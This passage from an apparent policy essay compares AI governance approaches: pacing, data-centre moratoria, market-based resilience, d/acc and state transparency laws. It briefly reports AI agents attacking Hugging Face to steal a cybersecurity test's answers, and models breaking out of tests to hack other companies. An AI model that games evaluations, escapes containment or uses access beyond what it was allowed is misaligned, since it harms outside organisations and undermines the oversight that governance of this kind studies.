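Several forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) use the same model of AI progress, from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Larsen and Dean's rough estimate also comes from this group.

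| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late while other research continues | 2–3 days | Dangerous abilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | AI does all AI research | Lifland |
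| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | AI can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap on research compute | About a year | Runaway self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

The figures aren't independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are, but they suggest that the waiting period would fall well short of the extra year or two Amodei wants. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which is stricter than what Amodei proposed.

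Anthropic has adopted the weaker measures voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it postponed its next big training run from November to at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. That transfer may matter more than the delay, because extra time reduces risk only if people use it for safety. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) raised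 the slower speed in that comparison from 50 to 85 km/h.

### A moratorium on data centres

The campaign against data centres began mostly with worries about electricity bills, water and noise. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, paused applications for new data centres for a year. That December more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, and Senator Bernie Sanders backed one on the broader ground that it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's harms.

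Officials can enforce a moratorium on data center construction without AI expertise, because planning boards can refuse permits, utilities can refuse new grid connections, and anyone can see whether a company is building. Local moratoriums usually end on a set date, while the one Sanders proposed would end only when Congress passed AI regulation. This condition would give AI companies a reason to support regulation, but it would also let a small group of senators prolong the moratorium by blocking every bill.

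The moratorium limits buildings and electricity, which are only loosely related to danger. A company can double its compute without a new site by switching to chips that do twice as much work for the same power. It can also build in another country, or move chips from serving customers to research. The moratorium has the opposite weakness to Larsen and Dean's cap, because it restrains total compute but leaves companies free to put all of it into making models more capable. It is a reasonable way to protect a town's water supply, but it would make sense as a safety measure only alongside a rule about what the existing chips may be used for.

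### What a slowdown would cost

Critics say a halt would only move the work abroad. Scher and colleagues largely agree when only one country halts. They estimate that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even a pact between the two countries would gain only a couple of years unless they enforced it elsewhere. The draft treaty therefore permits sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities that are building superintelligence. Such an attack could start a war, a serious danger to weigh against the risk it would remove.

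A slower pace puts less at stake. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If a 60-day wait set American companies back the full 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate, and China didn't slow at all, the wait would erase between a third and 70 per cent of that lead. But China would probably slow somewhat because, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*, its developers would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more durable American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which a short delay would not change. However, that advantage depends on export controls holding, and China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

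A halt might also lead to a sudden jump in AI abilities once it ends. Suppose factories keep making chips during a three-year ban on large training runs, and the world's AI compute doubles every year. The first run after the ban could then be eight times as large as the last one before it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. MIRI proposes monitoring chip factories or shutting them down, so that the stockpile can't grow unseen. Pacing creates less of a backlog because training continues, although a company under a research cap could switch its chips back to research almost as soon as the cap ended. The data-centre moratorium limits the backlog best, since chips are of little use without a building and a power supply.

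Delay would also cause deaths if AI would otherwise prevent them. Amodei expects it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A rough calculation shows how much delay this argument rules out. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Even if advanced AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. A 20-year halt would have to lower that chance by about 15 points, which is impossible if the chance is only 10 per cent to begin with. The case for a very long halt therefore depends on a much higher estimate of the risk, such as that of Yudkowsky and Soares, or on giving weight to future generations. MIRI's treaty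 would somewhat reduce the deaths caused by delay, because it would allow existing models and specialised medical AI.

Finally, limits may protect the companies already ahead. David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". Some critics share his suspicion even though they want more regulation than he does. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argued that Trump was foolish to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

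The charge of regulatory capture fits some limits much better than others. A waiting period mostly restrains the company with the newest model and gives its rivals time to catch up, so a leading company would have little reason to invent one for its own benefit. Amodei would also apply his law only to companies at or near the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting states to stay free in most areas to pass stricter rules, and as saying that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points, though the bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden some state laws. MIRI's ban is more open to the objection, because the owners of today's best models could keep selling them while the compute limit stopped anyone from training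 a better one. Whatever the limit, companies shouldn't decide when a model counts as "significantly" more capable, because that decision determines whom the rule restrains.

### Public opinion

Americans tell pollsters they want caution. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and a condition like "until proven safe" is hard to disagree with.

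Gallup asked a more demanding question in a survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. This is better evidence, because choosing rules meant accepting slower development and the sponsor had no obvious interest in a slowdown. It shows support for oversight and perhaps for a slower pace, but not for a halt. Both surveys were taken before the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026, and neither shows how long people would be willing to wait or whether they would accept limits that China had not.

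## The case for relying on markets, existing law and adaptation

Public ownership, oversight and pacing all work through the companies that build AI. Defenders of markets would mostly leave those companies alone and rely on courts, competitors and better defences to limit harm from AI. They start from different beliefs. Adam Thierer distrusts political control of any technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks superintelligence might be only five years away and could end in disaster, but he also fears what governments would do with the power to prevent such a disaster.

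### Permissionless innovation

Thierer argues that people should be free to build and sell a new technology without asking permission first, an approach known as "permissionless innovation". Government would enforce existing laws and, according to Winter and Bullock's description of his view, help industry agree on voluntary standards. A bank that uses a model to turn down loan applicants because of their race already breaks the same laws as a bank whose staff do it by hand. In testimony to Congress, Thierer quoted a statement that laws on discrimination and data security apply to AI "just as they would in any other context".

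Thierer objects to public ownership largely because he doubts that officials can know which ideas will work. He made this case for the R Street Institute in June 2026, soon after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies. In a market, he argued, rival firms find out what works by trying different ideas, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to back. An example from Japan lends his argument some support. In the 1980s its government based its Fifth Generation computer project on logic programming, when few researchers took much interest in neural networks, the method behind every leading model today. Thierer would address worries about AI through broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to every industry.

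He does want one thing from Congress, a limit on AI regulation. *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025) proposes a period in which legislators would hold off on new AI rules, and in other testimony Thierer asked for a single national policy in place of many state ones. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. A learning period makes sense only if legislators learn from it, and companies hold most of the evidence about what their models do. Without a duty to report incidents, legislators might know little more after ten years than they did at the start.

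### AI as normal technology

The most influential version of this case is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they accept that AI may be transformative. They expect the transformation to take decades because it has four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits adapt. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up the first stage but does little to speed up the last.

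Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

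In dangerous work, some of the delay in adopting AI is deliberate. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Hospitals that have had this experience are unlikely to rush to hand decisions to the next model.

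Slow adoption of AI doesn't protect people from criminals, who can use it to attack a hospital without having to reorganise the hospital first. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson agreed with them about the economy but thought the risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary measures. They answer that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Free programs have been able to find software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems.

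They also doubt that developers can build a model that reliably refuses harmful work, because whether the work is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Public bodies would pay for security testing at hospitals, schools and power grids, reward people who report flaws, screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They would also require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers, promote competition and clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. Displaced workers would get training and a stronger safety net. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger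 and Narayanan, 2026) adds that AI could develop in ways that help workers instead of replacing them, but that economic incentives partly favor replacement. Markets alone may therefore not produce the kind of AI that Narayanan wants.

It is easy to underestimate how much work resilience takes. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If a security team needed two weeks at each, checking them all within six months would take about 460 teams, not counting those needed for schools and power stations. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. This is a weakness in their position, because the policy they call normal would require more of government than restricting companies, which they call extraordinary.

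They would still set a high bar for extraordinary measures, meaning those that act on predicted harm, fall on people other than the culprits, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did all three. They are more relaxed about export controls on chips and voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. Their main objection is to non-proliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best, so officials would have to restrict more and more research to maintain non-proliferation. Depending on a few models would also be dangerous, just as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

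### Defensive acceleration

Buterin would speed up technologies that protect people, favouring those that leave power widely spread. *d/acc* (2025) illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus from a single breath, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from open instructions. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that to 1.5, and masks and testing cut it by another 40 per cent, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies out. Several moderately effective measures can therefore end an outbreak without anyone ordering a lockdown.

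Buterin expects a hostile AI to attack in similar ways to hostile people, by hacking computers, making a plague or manipulating the public, so the same defences would help against both. These defences are hard to fund because a company earns little from a vaccine recipe or security tool that anyone may copy. Buterin wants public funding for such work, but does not trust officials to choose the projects. One alternative he has promoted, quadratic funding, adds more money to projects with many small donors than to those with a few rich ones. He concedes that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing.

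The criticism he found most compelling was that there may be too little time for any of this. If superintelligence is a few years away, governments have to slow the dangerous technologies as well as speed up the protective ones. His first answer is to hold the users of AI liable, since they decide what it does, and then the companies that build it or offer it as a service, since they can afford to pay. He also suggests making the owners of computers or laboratories liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe. That would give owners a reason to fix security flaws, but it could also bankrupt a small hospital whose computers were hijacked. Public help with security, as Kapoor and Narayanan propose, seems fairer to institutions that can't afford to protect themselves.

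If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Chips in data centres would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so a government couldn't exempt its own military. If the world's compute doubles every year, a 90 per cent cut would take it back a little over three years, and a 99 per cent cut nearly seven. This is much harsher than Amodei's waiting period, and it would work only if governments had made manufacturers fit the controls years earlier. Buterin considers both liability and the pause stopgaps, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

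### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Nuclear power is probably the best historical example for defenders of markets. Strict regulation helped make reactors too expensive to compete, so countries went on burning coal. Winter and Bullock, who want governments to build capacity before regulating heavily, accept that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result.

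They reply that nuclear physics also produced the bomb, and hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy one. Transformative AI might well be as important militarily as nuclear fission was. Anyone who wants no new regulation is therefore tacitly assuming that AI will never become that powerful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare nuclear weapons with nuclear power, but draw a different lesson. States raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race in nuclear power, because an accident at a power plant mainly hurts the country that allowed it. They therefore see little reason for states to compete in using AI carelessly. But they expressly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not answer Winter and Bullock on this point.

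The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails when it comes to materials. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent, so inspectors can permit one and forbid the other. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help either the hospital or its attacker, and nothing in the model's weights distinguishes the two uses. This supports Winter and Bullock's view that governments will have to regulate something, but it equally supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that controls copied from nuclear weapons would be very hard to enforce.

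### The three futures

Markets, courts and adaptation work best if AI changes society over decades. Judges can then settle liability case by case, firms can learn from each other's mistakes, and workers have time to change jobs. The approach also does well if progress stops, since governments will have held back little beneficial technology and the defences will still be useful. In the British "Open Frontier" scenario, where criminals hack with downloadable models that nobody can withdraw, resilience is almost the only policy left.

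This approach does badly if capabilities jump within months. Lawsuits take years, and trial and error is a poor method when a single error could be irreversible. Existing defences would help for a while, but there would be little time to build new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this scenario and think people can keep control of advanced AI through ordinary engineering, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each system can reach. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong calls that belief "deeply wrong" but thinks their policies may be right anyway, because it would be too risky for a country facing an abnormal technology to slow down its own defences. The case for resilience, at least, doesn't depend on the forecast of slow change.

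### Slow diffusion after 2026

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits that forecast. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Thompson saw no convincing sign in the economic figures that anything unusual was happening to jobs.

Software is the clearest exception, since models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that his own profession was the first to face the question of how to adapt. Programmers can test code almost immediately, and their mistakes are usually easy to fix, which isn't true of surgery or lawsuits. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended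 ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that agents could not yet replace researchers, but agents can speed up AI research without writing a publishable paper, for instance by making training code run faster.

Incidents during development are harder to reconcile with the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene. But Representative Sara Jacobs complained that some models had broken out of tests and hacked other companies. Such a model harms outsiders before it goes on sale. Defences at the other companies would still help, so the case for resilience holds, but the claim that governments can worry less about development looks weaker than it did in 2025.

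In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's effects will come slowly even if models keep improving quickly, so a breakthrough in capabilities is no reason to doubt their forecast. By that standard, the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't count against it. Their position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about what happens outside the laboratory, or about AI improving itself, can test the forecast.

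### What would change their minds

They do say what such evidence would look like. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong, and they concede in a footnote that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement happens. By November Kapoor and colleagues were setting up a research organisation, STABL, to measure progress towards it and give early warning. The original essay also contains predictions that others can check. It predicts that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Very rapid adoption in high-stakes work would also count against the theory, and if AI began to help attackers more than defenders, their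 case against restricting it would be much weaker.

Buterin's trigger is warning signs that near-superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophe. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed had no such trigger and would have lasted the full ten years regardless of what models became able to do.

Some of these policies would be easier to reverse than others. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote openly released models, cautiously and for now, though they accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. If the warning comes and governments stop promoting open models, they still can't take back the ones already released.

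## The case for building public capacity before choosing

Winter and Bullock would put off the choice between ownership, oversight, pacing and markets. In the meantime, governments would pay for the staff, information and legal tools to carry out whichever of these turned out to be necessary. The two lawyers published the plan in April 2026 under the name "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions:

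1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what it will endanger or how best to govern it.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

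Defenders of markets would dispute the third assumption. Good evidence supports the fourth. New York's legislature passed a law on frontier AI in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, and the office that runs it doesn't have to report on what it has learned until 2028.

Preparing while waiting to choose is a moderate idea. The word "radical" refers to how much governments would commit to it. Winter and Bullock want them to put almost any amount of money, effort and political capital into preparation, and to worry only about measures that would hold back innovation.

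This differs from the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids anything that might endanger the public until somebody proves it safe. Winter and Bullock object that regulation can also do harm. A subtler version holds that extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would keep developing AI if democracies held back. The second reply is weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which would bind China too.

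The plan also differs from anticipatory governance, in which regulators predict a technology's course and write detailed rules in advance. Congress tried this for home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost immediately. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) also discussed the danger that European regulators would write rules they lacked the expertise to enforce, in a June interview titled *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*.

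### Finding out what companies know

The plan starts with information. Transparency laws make companies publish facts about their models, so that academics and campaigners can study them, not only officials. Reporting laws make companies give more sensitive facts to an agency in confidence. California and New York have each combined the two. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. Companies have been able to register under New York's law, the RAISE Act, since 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

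| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
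| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on catastrophic risk | No protection |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both laws place their heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The states hold each company to its own promises and do not specify how safe a model has to be. SB 53 sets no particular standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

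That gives voluntary commitments some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lets a company change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore relax a limit that its newest model was about to cross. The fines are also small, since New York's maximum of $3 million is about what a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 80 minutes.

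Winter and Bullock consider state transparency laws a decent substitute for a federal one, but they would rather have companies send confidential reports to the federal government, because few states can handle such material securely. To carry out President Biden's reporting order, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to send it one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but didn't oppose the idea, and the proposal ended when the order was revoked.

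California's reporting system missed the first big incident after the system began. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reports that a state emergency official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. California's law, SB 53, requires a report only for deaths or injuries, for harm on a catastrophic scale, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An attack on a company's servers can easily meet none of these conditions. New York's faster deadline would not have helped, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, defines incidents the same way. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

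Laws that are supposed to produce evidence have a serious flaw if companies have to report only disasters, because officials will learn very little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may be wrong and late rules may come after the damage. It presents California's SB 53 as a way out because the law generates evidence for better rules. Reports of near misses, which airlines already file, would teach officials much more than reports of disasters alone. New York's office may be able to ask for them, since it can add reporting requirements by regulation, but California would need a new law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators opened their December session with bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers.

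Employees can tell officials what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects them from retaliation when they disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general law, which covers reports of illegal conduct, but a company can do something very dangerous legally. Winter and Bullock wrote just after Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and they thought releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

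The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would fill this gap. It would protect anyone who tells the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the company has broken the law. American railway workers already have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions. As of April 2026, the bill had not become law.

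Information also has to reach someone who can use it. California and New York allow but don't require their offices to pass incident reports to other agencies. Winter and Bullock want secure channels set up between agencies before an emergency, and similar channels between allied countries. Britain's AISI, for example, shares its test results with CAISI. Winter and Bullock also want companies to have assurance that exchanging certain safety information with competitors does not violate antitrust law.

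Governments also need their own evidence. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but any of these companies could withdraw. Winter and Bullock therefore propose writing CAISI into law, giving it more money and a wider remit, and subsidising independent testers such as METR. Running tests also gives testers useful practice, even when they find nothing.

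### Rules that can change

A trigger-based rule takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. Congress might require that if a government test shows a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer must keep it off the market until its safeguards pass a second test. If no model ever reached that level, the rule would impose almost no burden. Legislators could also debate it calmly, instead of in the week after an attack. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require a private version, in which each company defines its own danger thresholds and explains what it will do when a model crosses one. A public version would need a test that the company can't easily dispute and an official authorized to declare that the condition has been met.

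The definitions in a law can go out of date even faster than its rules. California's SB 1047, a tougher forerunner of SB 53, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, then one of the best reasoning models. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. That figure somewhat exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out earlier experiments and the later training that turned the model into R1. But if SB 1047 had become law, Californian legislators would have needed a new bill to lower the threshold.

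An agency could have changed it within months. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think the sponsors probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups. The trade-off is that an agency that can redefine "frontier model" can also extend the law to companies that legislators meant to leave alone. Legislators could limit how far the agency may move the threshold and keep the right to overrule its decisions.

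New York repeated the mistake five months after R1 appeared. The RAISE Act, as first passed, also relied on a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the agreement to replace that test with one based on revenue. The new definition would still miss a model like R1, which used about a twenty-fifth of the 10²⁶ operations that both states require. Neither state lets an agency change that number. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Winter and Bullock consider these laws a sensible start, but the laws therefore lack the flexible definitions that the two call for in their own plan.

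### Is a 5 per cent chance enough?

Winter and Bullock defend the spending by arguing that even if there is a 95 per cent chance that the money for a measure is wasted, a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect would justify the cost "a thousand times over". At those odds, a measure is worthwhile if success would bring a benefit of more than 20 times its cost. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, the benefit of success must be 20,000 times the cost.

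A testing agency that cost $1 billion a year for ten years and had a 5% chance of success would break even if success were worth $200 billion. That is a modest requirement, since the covid pandemic cost the world many times as much. A thousandfold return would require a benefit of $200 trillion, about two years of the world's output. This is much harder to justify, because the benefit includes only the value the agency adds, not the whole value of a successful transition to advanced AI. If a good outcome is worth $1,000 trillion and the agency, when it works, makes that outcome 0.1 percentage points more likely, the benefit is $1 trillion. The expected benefit is then $50 billion, or five times the cost. That return still makes the agency a good investment, but it doesn't justify almost unlimited spending.

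The calculation also leaves out the chance that officials misuse what they are given. If that chance is m and the misuse would cause harm H, the expected gain falls to 0.05B − mH − C. The table shows this expected gain for the same agency, with B at $1 trillion and C at $10 billion.

| Chance of misuse | Harm from misuse | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $40 billion |
| 1 per cent | $1 trillion | $30 billion |
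| 1 per cent | $4 trillion | Nothing |
| 5 per cent | $1 trillion | A loss of $10 billion |

Higher stakes do not make the plan worthwhile in the last case. If AI were ten times as important, the benefit and the harm might both grow tenfold, and the expected loss would still be $10 billion. The importance of AI is a good reason to disregard the financial cost but not the risk of misuse, which becomes more harmful as AI becomes more powerful.

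Winter and Bullock seem to accept this in practice. They left wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could abuse them, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Most of what they recommend is hard to turn against citizens, since an agency that is very good at testing models can't do much damage with that skill alone. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Some risk remains, because officials who learn from a confidential report that a model is unusually good at hacking can prepare defenses but might also want to use it themselves.

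The calculation works poorly for political capital, because governments can't borrow more of it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. If almost every measure passes the 5 per cent test, legislators can't use the test to choose which few to enact.

### Objections to waiting

When Bullock (2026) restated the plan in July, he expected some readers to find it too weak. His Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, has a segment on the suspicion that the plan suits the industry. The history of the state laws gives critics some support. CSIS found that bills close to what companies already did became law, while more demanding ones failed. California and New York both dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their bills before they became law, though Illinois kept it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s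 to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stronger Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, thinks the veto was wrong.

Winter and Bullock don't want to leave decisions to the companies, which they expect to put shareholders ahead of the public. They would add independent audits once reporting works, and reform liability law so that companies have to pay for more of the harm they cause. The objection is therefore stronger against the laws that states have passed than against their plan. But a company that supports the easy first steps may well oppose the later ones.

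Another objection is that capacity achieves nothing if politicians are unwilling to use it. SB 53 lets California's emergency office read reports and pass them on, but gives it no power to restrain a model. Winter and Bullock's plan doesn't include such a power either, so in a crisis a president would have to rely on old statutes, as the Trump administration did in June. Bullock replies that if rapid progress leads to a surge in public demand for regulation, a prepared government could give a competent, targeted response, which companies might also prefer. He has also supported the July FRONTIER Act, which would provide the missing power through temporary suspension orders.

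The two also argue that their measures are politically feasible, so people who want stricter rules should support these measures in the meantime. In April they saw no realistic chance that a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres would soon become law. That still looks right, but the three bills before Congress in December would go well beyond their plan.

The hardest objection is that AI's abilities could jump within months, in which case a government that had chosen to wait would in effect have chosen not to regulate. Winter and Bullock answer that this is why preparation must start now, and they concede that at some point preparation may no longer be enough. But they want governments to regulate when the need becomes "clear" and don't say what would make it clear. A reader who commented on Bullock's July essay called this the harder problem.

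Their own examples suggest that experts tend to recognise rapid growth late. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that growth in solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year, enough to multiply output ninefold in ten years. Some epidemiologists dismissed covid in early 2020 because it was still less common than flu. Officials who misjudged AI in the same way would wait until it was too late to use the options they had kept open. Trigger-based rules are the plan's best answer to this problem, because legislators would decide in advance what evidence is enough to act on.

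Waiting can also eliminate options. Once a foreign government has stolen a model's weights, no later law can get them back. Winter and Bullock recognise this danger but propose only voluntary security standards, with compliance as a condition of federal grants and contracts. A developer that took no federal money could ignore them. If the aim is to keep options open, governments have good reason to make those standards compulsory now.

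## Would governments recognise the change in time to act?

All five positions depend on a guess about timing. The warning time is the period after the first reliable sign that AI is becoming dangerous when action can still help. Officials need time to notice the sign, check it, decide what to do and act. A policy can work only if this response time is shorter than the warning time.

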